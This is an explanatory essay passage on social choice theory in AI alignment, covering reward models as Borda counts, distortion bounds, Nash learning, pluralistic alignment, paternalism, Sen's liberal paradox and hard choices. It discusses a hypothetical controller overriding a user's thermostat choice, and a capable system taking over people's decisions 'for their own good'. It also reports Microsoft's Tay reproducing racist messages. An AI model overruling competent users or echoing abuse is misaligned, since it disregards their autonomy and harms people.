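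The number of examples needed depends mainly on whether the learner is given the weights that the official assigns to different people. If it is, the number grows with the logarithm of the population, so going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles it. If the learner has to work out the weights as well, the number grows with the population multiplied by its logarithm, and the same change multiplies it by about 2,000. If the official's recorded preferences are randomly wrong with probability ρ, the number also rises in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Compared with error-free records, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples when a tenth of the records are wrong, and 25 times as many when four-tenths are.

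These results are encouraging about how much data the learner needs, but it starts with everyone's utilities on a common scale, so someone must already have made the hard comparisons between people. It also requires a model of the official's mistakes, because an official who closes the schools may care most about the vulnerable or may have overestimated the danger. Predicting the official's decisions successfully also does not show that the official's priorities were good.

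Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) also put this question to 300 UK adults in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. Participants read about five imaginary lives, from a delightful one to a lonely one with serious health problems. They then chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them, but not which group they would be in. The researchers lowered the chance of the worse life from one in two, to as little as one in a million, until participants accepted the unequal policy. Other questions offered similar gambles that affected only the participant.

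Excluding gambles that involved death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality and 79% to personal risk. The typical participant treated a step down as 2.2 times as important as a step up for themselves, and 4 times as important for society. Neither figure was related to participants' politics. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 out of 10, and the researchers calculated that a typical participant would accept everyone having 5.69 instead of the actual spread. That estimate is fragile because people tend to exaggerate tiny risks. When the researchers corrected for this using figures from an earlier experiment, the drop in average satisfaction that a typical participant would accept shrank from 1.76 points to at most 0.74.

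Richard Layard, who favours life satisfaction as a goal for governments, tried a more direct method in *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026). He and Oparina asked a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. With the importance of going from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer was 80 for going from 4 to 5, 60 for 7 to 8, and 49 for 9 to 10.

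They summarise the answers with a parameter α, estimated at 0.48, where the importance of an extra point is proportional to the starting level raised to the power −α. The step from 9 to 10 is then (9/2)^−0.48, or 49%, as important as the step from 2 to 3, which matches the median answer. In terms of power means, *q* is 1 − α, or 0.52. If the children's utilities were life satisfaction scores, the British public would be almost exactly undecided between the cartoon and the nature film.

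It would be a mistake to build that figure into a machine. A fifth of respondents said the question made no sense to them at all, and their answers implied an α of −0.10, a slight preference for helping the better-off. Among those who found it clear, α was between 0.6 and 0.7. The answer scale also stopped at 100, so nobody could rate any step above the one from 2 to 3. The choice of method affects the result even more. If going from 2 to 4 is worth 100, going from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey, but only between 2 and 13 in Cooper and colleagues' gambles.

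Sen and Weymark's objection applies here too. Someone may rate the step from 2 to 3 highly because they care about inequality, or because they think it improves a person's life more than the step from 9 to 10. Layard and Oparina assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced and mean much the same to everyone. They offer some evidence, such as that people's answers are about equally consistent at every level. Cooper and colleagues regard comparability as a serious problem. Before averaging their participants' utilities, they rescaled each person's to vary by the same amount across the UK population, which gives everyone equal influence. This rescaling is another way of choosing a scale, and in the example with two temperatures and three residents, it would again have made 18 the winner.

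### Judging by position instead of the total

Manski and Mullahy propose ranking policies without adding up utilities. Under each policy, they would order people from worst off to best off and look at the person at a chosen point, such as a tenth of the way along. The best policy is the one under which that person's utility is highest. Suppose treatment A leaves 80 patients in 100 with a quality of life of 0.9 and the rest with 0.1, while treatment B leaves everyone with 0.6. A is better on average (0.74 against 0.60) and at the halfway point (0.9 against 0.6), but B is better a tenth of the way along (0.6 against 0.1). The lower the chosen point, the greater the aversion to inequality, and choosing the lowest point gives Rawls's rule.

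This has real advantages for a system that learns from people. A utility monster can't take over, because multiplying the top person's utility by a million changes nothing at the chosen point. Nobody needs to know how large a gain is, only who is better off than whom. That is still a comparison between people, however, so it would not rescue a controller that has only the thermostat record. (Berdoz and Wattenhofer's table leaves out the positions between lowest and highest because it covers only power means.)

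However, the method ignores everyone else in the line. If we judge by the halfway point, a policy that ruins the lives of the worst-off tenth counts as no worse, as long as the person in the middle is unaffected. Manski proposes checking further points in a set order when the first one gives a tie. This helps only with exact ties, so a tiny gain at the first point would still outweigh a disaster at the second.

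Manski and Mullahy also doubt that anyone will learn the population's utilities by watching what people do. A choice shows that the person liked the chosen option at least as much as the others on offer, but it leaves the rest of their ranking unknown. Manski and Mullahy would rather ask people about hypothetical choices, which researchers can design to cover cases that seldom arise in real life. However, people's actual choices may differ from what they say in a survey.

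## What does training on pooled human judgments maximise?

Companies that train chatbots already ask annotators to read a question and two possible answers and pick the better one. They gather many thousands of these comparisons from many annotators, often without recording who made which, and fit one reward model to all of them. They use the logistic choice model as if a single person had made every choice. They then train the chatbot to be more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

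In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on this process and point out that it treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable if the annotators are checking arithmetic. But if they disagree about whether a joke is cruel, the fitting still has to produce one score for the joke. That score is in effect the result of a vote, under a rule the company may not know it has adopted.

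### The Borda count

The rule is the Borda count, which scores each answer by the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question about where to go on holiday. They prefer Rome to Crete 60% of the time, Rome to Iceland 55% of the time, and Crete to Iceland 70% of the time. Rome's Borda score is the average of 60% and 55%, or 57.5%. Crete scores 55% and Iceland 37.5%, so Rome wins.

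The link between reward models and Borda is exact in an ideal case, where the company has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and let σ(*x*) stand for 1/(1 + e^−*x*), the logistic curve. Training looks for the scores *r* that minimise

$$-\,\mathrm{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\ln\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

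where E is an average over randomly drawn pairs of answers. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one answer's score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) to zero gives

$$\mathrm{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathrm{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of it. The prediction depends on *y* only through *r*(*y*) and rises with *r*(*y*), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Versions of this result go back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

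Borda tends to favour answers that do fairly well against every alternative over answers that some people love and others hate. This can produce sensible compromises, though critics say it rewards blandness. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, discarding the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats, regardless of the margin.

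A chatbot can also word the same answer in many ways, and these near-duplicates affect Borda scores. Suppose the annotators see a second answer that recommends Iceland in slightly different words. Rome's average against its three rivals is now 56.7%, while Crete's rises to 60%, so Crete wins although nobody has changed their mind. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone then has to decide what counts as close. Two cake recipes may be almost identical except that only one mentions nuts, and that difference matters to someone with a nut allergy.

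### How strong preferences disappear

When there are only two options, an option's Borda score is simply its share of the votes. If the controller in the flat pools the three residents' solo choices, the share for 21 degrees is

$$\frac{0.98+0.18+0.18}{3}=44.7\%$$

The pooled model therefore scores 18 degrees above 21 degrees, by ln(0.553/0.447) = 0.21. Fitting a separate model to each resident and adding up the gaps in score put 21 degrees ahead instead, by 3.89 to 3.04.

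The two methods disagree because the logistic curve is S-shaped. A small increase in the utility gap noticeably changes the choices of someone who is nearly indifferent, but even a large increase barely changes the choices of someone who already picks the same option almost every time. If Ana's gap doubled, she would pick 21 on 99.96% of evenings instead of 98%. The pooled share for 21 could never exceed 45.3%, however much she came to hate the cold.

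This isn't obviously a fault, since the record doesn't put the three residents' gaps on a common scale. Limiting Ana's influence also guards against an accidental utility monster and leaves her little to gain by exaggerating. But the limit would be the same if Ana had a medical condition that made 18 degrees dangerous.

The designer also cannot recover the sum by working backwards from the pooled share. In a second flat, all three residents might be close to indifferent, each with a gap of 0.21 in favour of 18 and so picking 21 on 44.7% of evenings. The pooled records of the two flats would be identical, but the second flat's sum favours 18. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that pooled comparisons cannot reliably identify the option with the highest average utility, even with two options and unlimited data. The only exception is when the probability of choosing an option rises in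 a straight line with the gap in utility, because the designer could then work out people's average gap from the average of their choice probabilities.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and copying that person's choice. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. In the flat, a controller that copied choices this way would choose 21 on 44.7% of evenings.

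Developers often train models to favour high-reward answers more strongly than this. Under the usual training objective, the ideal result makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times e^*kr*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *k* sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If the controller starts out choosing the two temperatures equally often, *k* = 1 gives the 44.7%. With *k* = 10, it would choose 21 on only 10.5% of evenings, so a narrow majority would get its preferred temperature on almost nine evenings in ten.

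### Overruling a unanimous preference

Borda at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Real reward models don't always satisfy it, because they calculate every answer's score from features of the text using the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Training on pooled judgments can produce a reward model that ranks two answers the opposite way from every annotator. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model scores answers only by length, multiplying the number of paragraphs by a single weight. Annotators compare answers of one to ten paragraphs. They all prefer the longer answer in every pair, except that they all prefer nine paragraphs to ten. The best fit is a positive weight, because it gets 44 of the 45 pairs right. The model therefore scores ten paragraphs above nine, although every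 annotator preferred nine.

A model with more features could avoid this mistake. But Halpern and colleagues discuss a theorem about models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. For each of a large family of training methods, including the standard one, there are features and a population for which such a model reverses a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule does. Later work extends the result to richer models. The theorem does not establish how often trained models do this in practice, and large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous.

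### How much utility can pooling lose?

A method that cannot find the best option might still find a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\text{worst case of}\;\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}$$

The worst case is over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow the logistic model with their own utilities, and that everyone has the same rationality parameter *b*. They consider one question at a time and assume the method has unlimited comparisons.

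Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose *b* is 10 and a chatbot can answer a request for a cake recipe in many ways, only one of which warns about nuts. For 9% of users, the answer with the warning has a utility of 1 and every other answer has 0. For everyone else, the answer with the warning has a utility of 0 and every other answer has 0.02. The 9% almost always pick the warning, and the others, who barely care, pick it 45% of the time. Votes between any two answers therefore split about 50–50, so no method can tell from the votes which answer has the highest average utility. The answer with the warning averages 0.09, about five times the 0.018 of any other answer.

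In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{b}{4\,\sigma(b)-2}$$

Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of standard reward learning is at most *D*². When *b* is large, this distortion is at least about *b*, which is twice *D*.

| *b* | How often someone picks an answer worth 1 more | Lowest possible distortion (*D*) | Upper limit for standard reward learning (*D*²) |
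|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The figures get worse as people become more reliable, because only their lapses show how strongly they feel.

The penalty can make standard training far worse. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with *b* at 10, nearly everyone has a utility of 0.1 for answer A, 0 for B and 1 for C, but three people in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for the others. Almost all the annotators' comparisons involve C, which the starting model almost never gives. B beats C in about 3.5 of every 10,000 comparisons between them, mostly because of those three people, while A beats C in only 2.7, so B gets a higher reward than A. The penalty stops the chatbot from switching to C, and training pushes it towards B, although A's average utility is more than 300 times B's. In such cases the distortion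 grows exponentially with *b*. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

The example works only if annotators spend nearly all their time on an answer that the chatbot hardly ever gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch between the training comparisons and the starting model's answers. They analyse training that caps extreme rewards, and in their subtitle they call the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner".

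Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how far real disagreements resemble these worst cases by fitting individual preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine's dilemmas and chatbot answers. In these datasets, following a randomly chosen person's preferences lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare, because there was no small group with intense preferences opposed by a nearly indifferent majority. But among the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, both pooled training and maximising total welfare left some worse off than if the chatbot had picked answers at random. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare could prevent this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose.

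### Learning without a reward model

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, *D*, with or without the penalty. It estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another, instead of scoring each answer, then looks for a chatbot whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival chatbot that the penalty allows. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium of this contest. In the kitchen example, where blue beats green, green beats white and white beats blue, the method would choose each colour a third of the time, since any fixed colour would lose to one of the others.

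The proof is short. For utilities between 0 and 1, we can bound the S-shaped curve by straight lines, and straight lines let us replace individual utilities with averages. If *U* is the average utility of a chatbot's answers, then for any two chatbots *x* and *y*,

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{b}{4}\,U(x)-\big(\sigma(b)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y)$$

Let *x* be the chatbot that Nash learning produces and *y* the one with the highest average utility. Since *x* wins at least half the time, the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives that *U*(*y*) is at most *D* times *U*(*x*). The proof for standard reward learning has to compare both answers with a random third one, so it uses these bounds twice and the resulting factor is *D*².

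This is a better guarantee, but Nash learning still uses only the pooled votes. In the flat, 18 degrees beats 21 by 55.3% to 44.7%, so without a penalty the controller would choose 18 every evening. Both guarantees also depend on everyone's utilities having the same limits and the same *b*. That is a way of comparing different people's utilities, and the votes provide no evidence for it.

### What better information costs

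One remedy is to ask each person more than one question. With a single vote per person, the company can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one evenly divided between strong opposing views, because both split 50–50. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in the population. The company could then maximise the sum, the minimum or anything else. But it has to record which answers came from the same person and use a method that looks for patterns across them. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't bring the worst case below *D* for either standard reward learning or Nash learning.

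Using response times allows people to remain anonymous. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence reaches the threshold. The paper derives a formula that estimates a person's utility gap from each choice and its response time. Each estimate is very noisy, but the errors cancel out over many people, even if each person makes only one choice. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1 as the amount of data grows.

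The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They fitted each person's weights on money and delay separately and averaged them. They then tried to recover the direction of that average, meaning the balance between money and delay, from a random sample of the choices with the names removed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. In angular terms, the method's error was about 3.6 degrees, compared with 6.5 for choices alone. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't show that pooling did much harm in this case, because choices alone already came close.

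Recording response times takes almost no effort, although standard datasets don't yet include them. A bigger problem is having to assume that everyone has the same threshold. Someone who is cautious about every decision would appear to care less than other people. Chatbot answers also take time to read, so a slow response may come from a slow reader with strong opinions. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but their experiment did not involve chatbot answers.

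Another approach is to learn a separate reward model for each group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population has utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for options A, B and C, and the other half has 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so the data don't identify B as the compromise. If the designer learns each group's rewards separately, a rule that maximises the lower of the two utilities, or their product, will choose B. (The sum is the same for all three options.) The approach requires knowing who belongs to which group and deciding how much each group counts. It also assumes honest answers, and Zhong and colleagues note later research showing that people can manipulate such systems by misreporting what they want.

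Software can also sort people into groups by how they answer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets a company choose the number of groups, then learns one reward model and trains one robot controller for each. A separate controller for every user would have too few labels to learn from. It would also be expensive to check, since regulators require safety evidence for devices such as medical exoskeletons. In simulated walking tasks with few and unreliable labels, the grouped controllers did better on three measures of social welfare than either a single shared controller or individual ones. Grouping helps when each user has their own robot, but Ana, Ben and Carl would still have to agree on one temperature.

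The remaining remedy concerns whose judgments to collect. To save money, developers let an AI model predict many of the comparisons, and its predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a social welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with human labels. A comparison gets priority if the AI's prediction is probably wrong, the person belongs to a group the developer wants to favour, or the system currently predicts that person's judgments badly. "Utility" here means how accurately the training data represent someone's preferences, not how much the person benefits.

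The experiments used artificial users with known preferences. Replacing 20% of the AI's labels with true ones achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that came from replacing all of them. Choosing the comparisons the AI was least certain about, with the same priorities between people, achieved only 40–49%. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a random tenth of the users and gave no extra priority to badly predicted people, that tenth received over a third of the labels, and the training data became less accurate for the worst-represented users. But these priorities hardly affected the trained chatbot. In the two datasets where the researchers varied them, no measure of how well the chatbot predicted the original users' preferences changed by more than 0.13 percentage points.

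## Can a system serve someone's welfare and still fail to respect them?

Better data could fix many of the faults of pooled training, but some critics would object to the controller in the flat even if it knew exactly what was good for Ana, Ben and Carl.

### Overruling people for their own good

Suppose the controller has told Ana that the heat spoils her sleep, and she believes it but still turns the dial up to 21. If the controller locks the dial at 18, it acts paternalistically, meaning it interferes with her choice for her own good.

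John Stuart Mill, himself a utilitarian, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. His reasons are mostly about consequences. People usually know and care more about their own lives than outsiders do, so outsiders tend to interfere in the wrong way. People also develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Immanuel Kant objected to such interference even when it turns out well. He thought that people can set their own ends, and that anyone who forces a different idea of happiness on them treats them as children. In an essay of 1793 he called a government that did this the greatest despotism imaginable.

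The difference matters once a machine's choices would serve someone better than their own. Mill's first reason then no longer applies, and his second is weak here, since Ana won't develop much judgment by setting a thermostat. Kant's reason is as strong as before. The legal scholar Brownsword adds in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing, so regulators should protect the conditions for choosing. By that reasoning, a system that made cheating impossible would deprive people of a way to express their dignity, even though nobody ought to cheat.

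Utilitarians reply that accurate utilities already include the value people place on making their own choices. If deciding for herself is worth 5 to Ana, the controller leaves the dial alone when the extra sleep is worth 4 and locks it when the sleep is worth 6. On this account, a large enough benefit outweighs autonomy, and a more capable machine can provide such benefits more often. A system that could greatly improve people's careers, marriages and health would have reason to take over most of their decisions.

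Giving autonomy more weight doesn't help much. If autonomy had infinite value, the system could never make a drunk passenger wear a seat belt. It would also have to lock one person's dial whenever that stopped someone else from locking two other people's dials.

People often give up some autonomy in exchange for something else they want. A smoker gives his cigarettes to a friend and tells her not to hand them back, and Ana might ask the controller to lock the dial after midnight. A Kantian doesn't object to either arrangement. The Kantian objection is that the controller works out what Ana would accept in exchange for her autonomy and then makes the trade on her behalf.

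A utilitarian can still defend a firm rule against overruling competent adults, because machines make mistakes and people would live in fear of them. This is a good reason today, but it weakens as machines become more reliable. The Kantian position also has a weakness, because it allows some people to have much worse lives than they would have had with a small interference. Many people who dislike paternalism still support seat-belt laws.

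### Adding up separate lives

A patient who has a tooth drilled accepts pain today to avoid worse pain next month. The trade makes sense because the same person gets the pain and the benefit. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as if its members were a single person. When Carl has to sit through an evening at 21 degrees so that Ana can be warm, nobody compensates him. Robert Nozick agreed, arguing that there are only separate people and no larger being that bears the loss for its own greater good. In his view, the controller would be using Carl for Ana's benefit.

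The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example in which maximising total utility seems plainly wrong. Jones works at a television station, where some equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Suppose Jones would lose 10,000 units of utility by waiting until the match ends, and each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption. With more than a million viewers, total utility is higher if Jones waits. Most people think the station should rescue him right away, however many are watching.

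Utilitarians have several answers. The philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that we already accept similar trades. A lower speed limit would save some lives, but we keep the higher one because it makes driving slightly more convenient for millions of people. Anyone who says that small benefits can never add up to outweigh a terrible harm has to explain why this is acceptable. A common reply is that drivers share the risk and gain from the convenience themselves, whereas the people running the station know that Jones will suffer. Utilitarians also argue that adding up welfare does respect each person, because Jones's pain counts exactly as much as anyone else's.

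In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questioned the contrast between one life and many. He argued that a person is connected to their future self by things like memory and character, and that this connection is a matter of degree. If so, the boundary between lives is less important than Rawls assumed. This could mean that we may trade benefits and burdens between people as freely as within one life, or that we should be more careful about burdening our own future selves.

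Changing the social welfare function meets only part of the objection. A power mean with a low exponent would favour rescuing Jones, because it gives most weight to the worst-off. But it would also favour taking from Jones without his consent to help anyone worse off than him, and Nozick objected to that as well. He wanted rights to limit what anyone may do to raise social welfare, however it is calculated.

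### Two readers and one book

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even a small amount of individual liberty can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, whom he later called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it would do him good. Next best is reading it himself, and worst of all is leaving it unread. The following invented utilities fit these rankings:

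| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prude reads it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Now suppose that what someone reads is their own business. Prude should then decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better. Lewd should decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so Lewd reading it is better. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others, and none is best.

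The problem arises even when the two men's decisions have no outcome in common. Suppose one person decides between *a* and *b*, and another between *c* and *d*. The first ranks the four options *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The first person's decision puts *a* above *b*, and unanimity puts *b* above *c*. The second person's decision puts *c* above *d*, and unanimity puts *d* above *a*, so every option ranks below another and none is best. If both people have the right to decide between the same two options, they conflict as soon as they disagree. So no rule that works for every set of preferences, always finds a best option and respects unanimity can give even two people one protected choice each.

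Arrow's theorem no longer applies once we can compare people's utilities, but Sen's still does. Adding up the utilities in the table selects the outcome in which Prude reads a book he would rather not read. No choice of weights protects both people's choices, because ranking nobody reading above Prude reading requires Prude's weight to be more than three times Lewd's, while ranking Lewd reading above nobody reading requires it to be less than two-thirds of Lewd's. Any sum with positive weights favours an option that everyone prefers, so in some cases it must override somebody's protected choice.

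One way out is a trade in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and neither loses his liberty, because each has chosen to give something up. Sen doubted that this solves much. Prude would be tempted to turn the pages without reading, and checking on him would mean policing what he does in private. The two might also never make the deal, and a machine that imposed its terms would be acting without their consent.

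A second approach is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd would not count, so there would be no unanimous preference for making Prude read it. But this rule could also exclude a mother's wish that her adult son stop drinking, so somebody has to decide which concerns for other people count as meddling.

Nozick's solution keeps rights out of the ranking. Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd uses his right to read it, and society ranks only whatever their choices leave open. Lewd therefore reads the book, although both men would have preferred that Prude read it. A defender of rights has to accept such results, at least when people don't reach an agreement.

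### When there is nothing yet to infer

Sen's readers know what they want, but in some of life's most important choices, a person may have no preference for a machine to find.

Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that two options can be "on a par", which means that neither is better, yet they aren't equal. Such options are in the same neighbourhood of value but very different in kind. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they tasted equally good, improving the pie with a dollop of whipped cream would make it better than the sorbet. But you may find that it doesn't, in which case the two were not equal. Ignorance can't explain this, because you are the authority on how things taste to you. Careers can be like this too, so a slightly higher salary in law need not settle the choice between law and philosophy.

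A utility function can't represent this pattern, because the sorbet would need the same utility as both pies, while the pie with cream would need a higher utility than the plain one. Suppose someone picks each pie over the sorbet half the time, and picks the pie with cream over the plain pie 95% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting logistic model predicts that they will pick the pie with cream over the sorbet 66% of the time, and the sorbet over the plain pie 66% of the time, although they have neither preference.

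Chang thinks a person can resolve such a choice by committing to one of the options. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gives herself a new reason to choose philosophy. Goodman (2021) uses this idea against Russell's proposal in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. If what someone values depends partly on a commitment she hasn't made yet, her earlier behaviour can't reveal it. Goodman also cites psychological research suggesting that people often form preferences in the act of choosing, though this doesn't show that the options were on a par.

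Some philosophers reject parity. They say that "better career" is vague, like "bald", and that in borderline cases there is no fact about which option is better. Chang replies in *Human in the Loop!* that flipping a coin would then be a perfectly good way to decide, and she thinks it never is when options are on a par. Her reply is convincing for major choices like marriage, but less so for minor ones like picking a sorbet.

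A defender of Russell can accept parity and have the machine leave the decision to the person when it is uncertain what she prefers, then count her commitment once she has made it. This is a fair answer when there is time to wait, but the machine has to detect that the choice is hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains why behaviour may not reveal this. The record of someone's trip to Lisbon rather than Barcelona is the same whether they preferred Lisbon all along, picked arbitrarily between options they couldn't rank, or thought it over until they formed a preference.

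Wang suggests giving the machine several reward models that weight the person's goals slightly differently, and letting it form a preference only if all the models rank the options the same way. Suppose a career in law scores 8 for money and 4 for interest, while philosophy scores 3 and 9. Law wins if the weight on money is above 0.5. If any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, the models rank the careers differently and the machine treats the choice as hard. A small raise that takes law's money score to 8.5 lowers the threshold only to 0.48, so the choice stays hard, just as the whipped cream failed to settle the choice of dessert. A money score of 12 would lower the threshold to 0.36, and every model would score law higher.

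Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. It depends on someone choosing the range of reasonable weights. The same set of models could also represent mere uncertainty about the person's one true weight, so disagreement among the models doesn't by itself prove that the choice is hard in Chang's sense.

Chang wants a machine that recognises a hard choice to hand that choice back to people. She says in an interview (Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her publicly funded project to build this idea into AI systems. Wang objects that a self-driving car that kept handing decisions to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. But letting the car decide alone doesn't solve the problem for Chang's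 followers. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that a fully autonomous robot can't make the kind of commitment that resolves a hard choice for a person.

### From what people do to what a machine should do

Even when people have clear preferences, showing that a machine should satisfy them takes a further argument. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim and colleagues accuse many designers of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Dishonesty isn't right just because few people are honest, and a machine can't learn how it ought to behave from a record of human behaviour alone. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk by imitating people on Twitter. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began sending similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair learned better behaviour by watching pedestrians keep to the right, but it might have learned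 to jostle people if it had watched a crowded New York street.

A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values that people display. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Designers can keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but then the machine's ethics come from the designers' own principles, which they should state and defend.

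This objection is strong against imitation but weaker against utilitarianism. A utilitarian machine starts from the moral premise that we should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and it uses behaviour only to find out what those preferences are, not as something to copy, so there is no fallacy. The premise still needs a defence. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from his sum, which seems sensible, but he could not have learned to do so by watching sadists.

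Kim and colleagues would still maximise utility, but only among actions that pass two other tests. The first requires that people's reasons for an action would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, even without an emergency, to save time. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might start ignoring sirens, and then nobody would save any time. Researchers can study whether drivers would do so. Observation therefore helps show whether an action passes the test, although it doesn't justify the test itself.

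Under the second test, autonomy, nobody should act on a plan that they must rationally believe conflicts with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues include a person's reasons in the plan. For example, a woman plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and a passer-by drags her back. He has used force but hasn't interfered with her plan, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. Mill said much the same about seizing someone who is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge.

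This explains why correcting a mistake about facts seems less disrespectful than overruling someone's values. If Ana plans to have the flat at 21 unless it spoils her sleep, the controller can lower the temperature without violating her autonomy, but not if she would rather be warm than well rested. This depends on which conditions really belong to her plan, and a controller that intervenes too readily could treat every plan as if it included "unless it's bad for me".

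The argument for the principle is also open to question. Kim and colleagues say that if I violate your autonomy for some reason, I must accept that you could violate mine for the same reason, so I am in effect deciding not to do what I decide to do. But a committed paternalist could reply that she would happily be overruled whenever she was about to harm herself, and that position seems consistent.

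### Norms instead of a sum

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each kind of AI system be aligned with norms that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming anyone else. When the user faced a hard choice, a good assistant would help them understand it and would not pretend to know which option was best.

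Philosophers call such views contractualist. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Jones could reasonably reject a rule that left him under the equipment, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious. The viewers' complaints can't be added together, because each person objects only on their own behalf.

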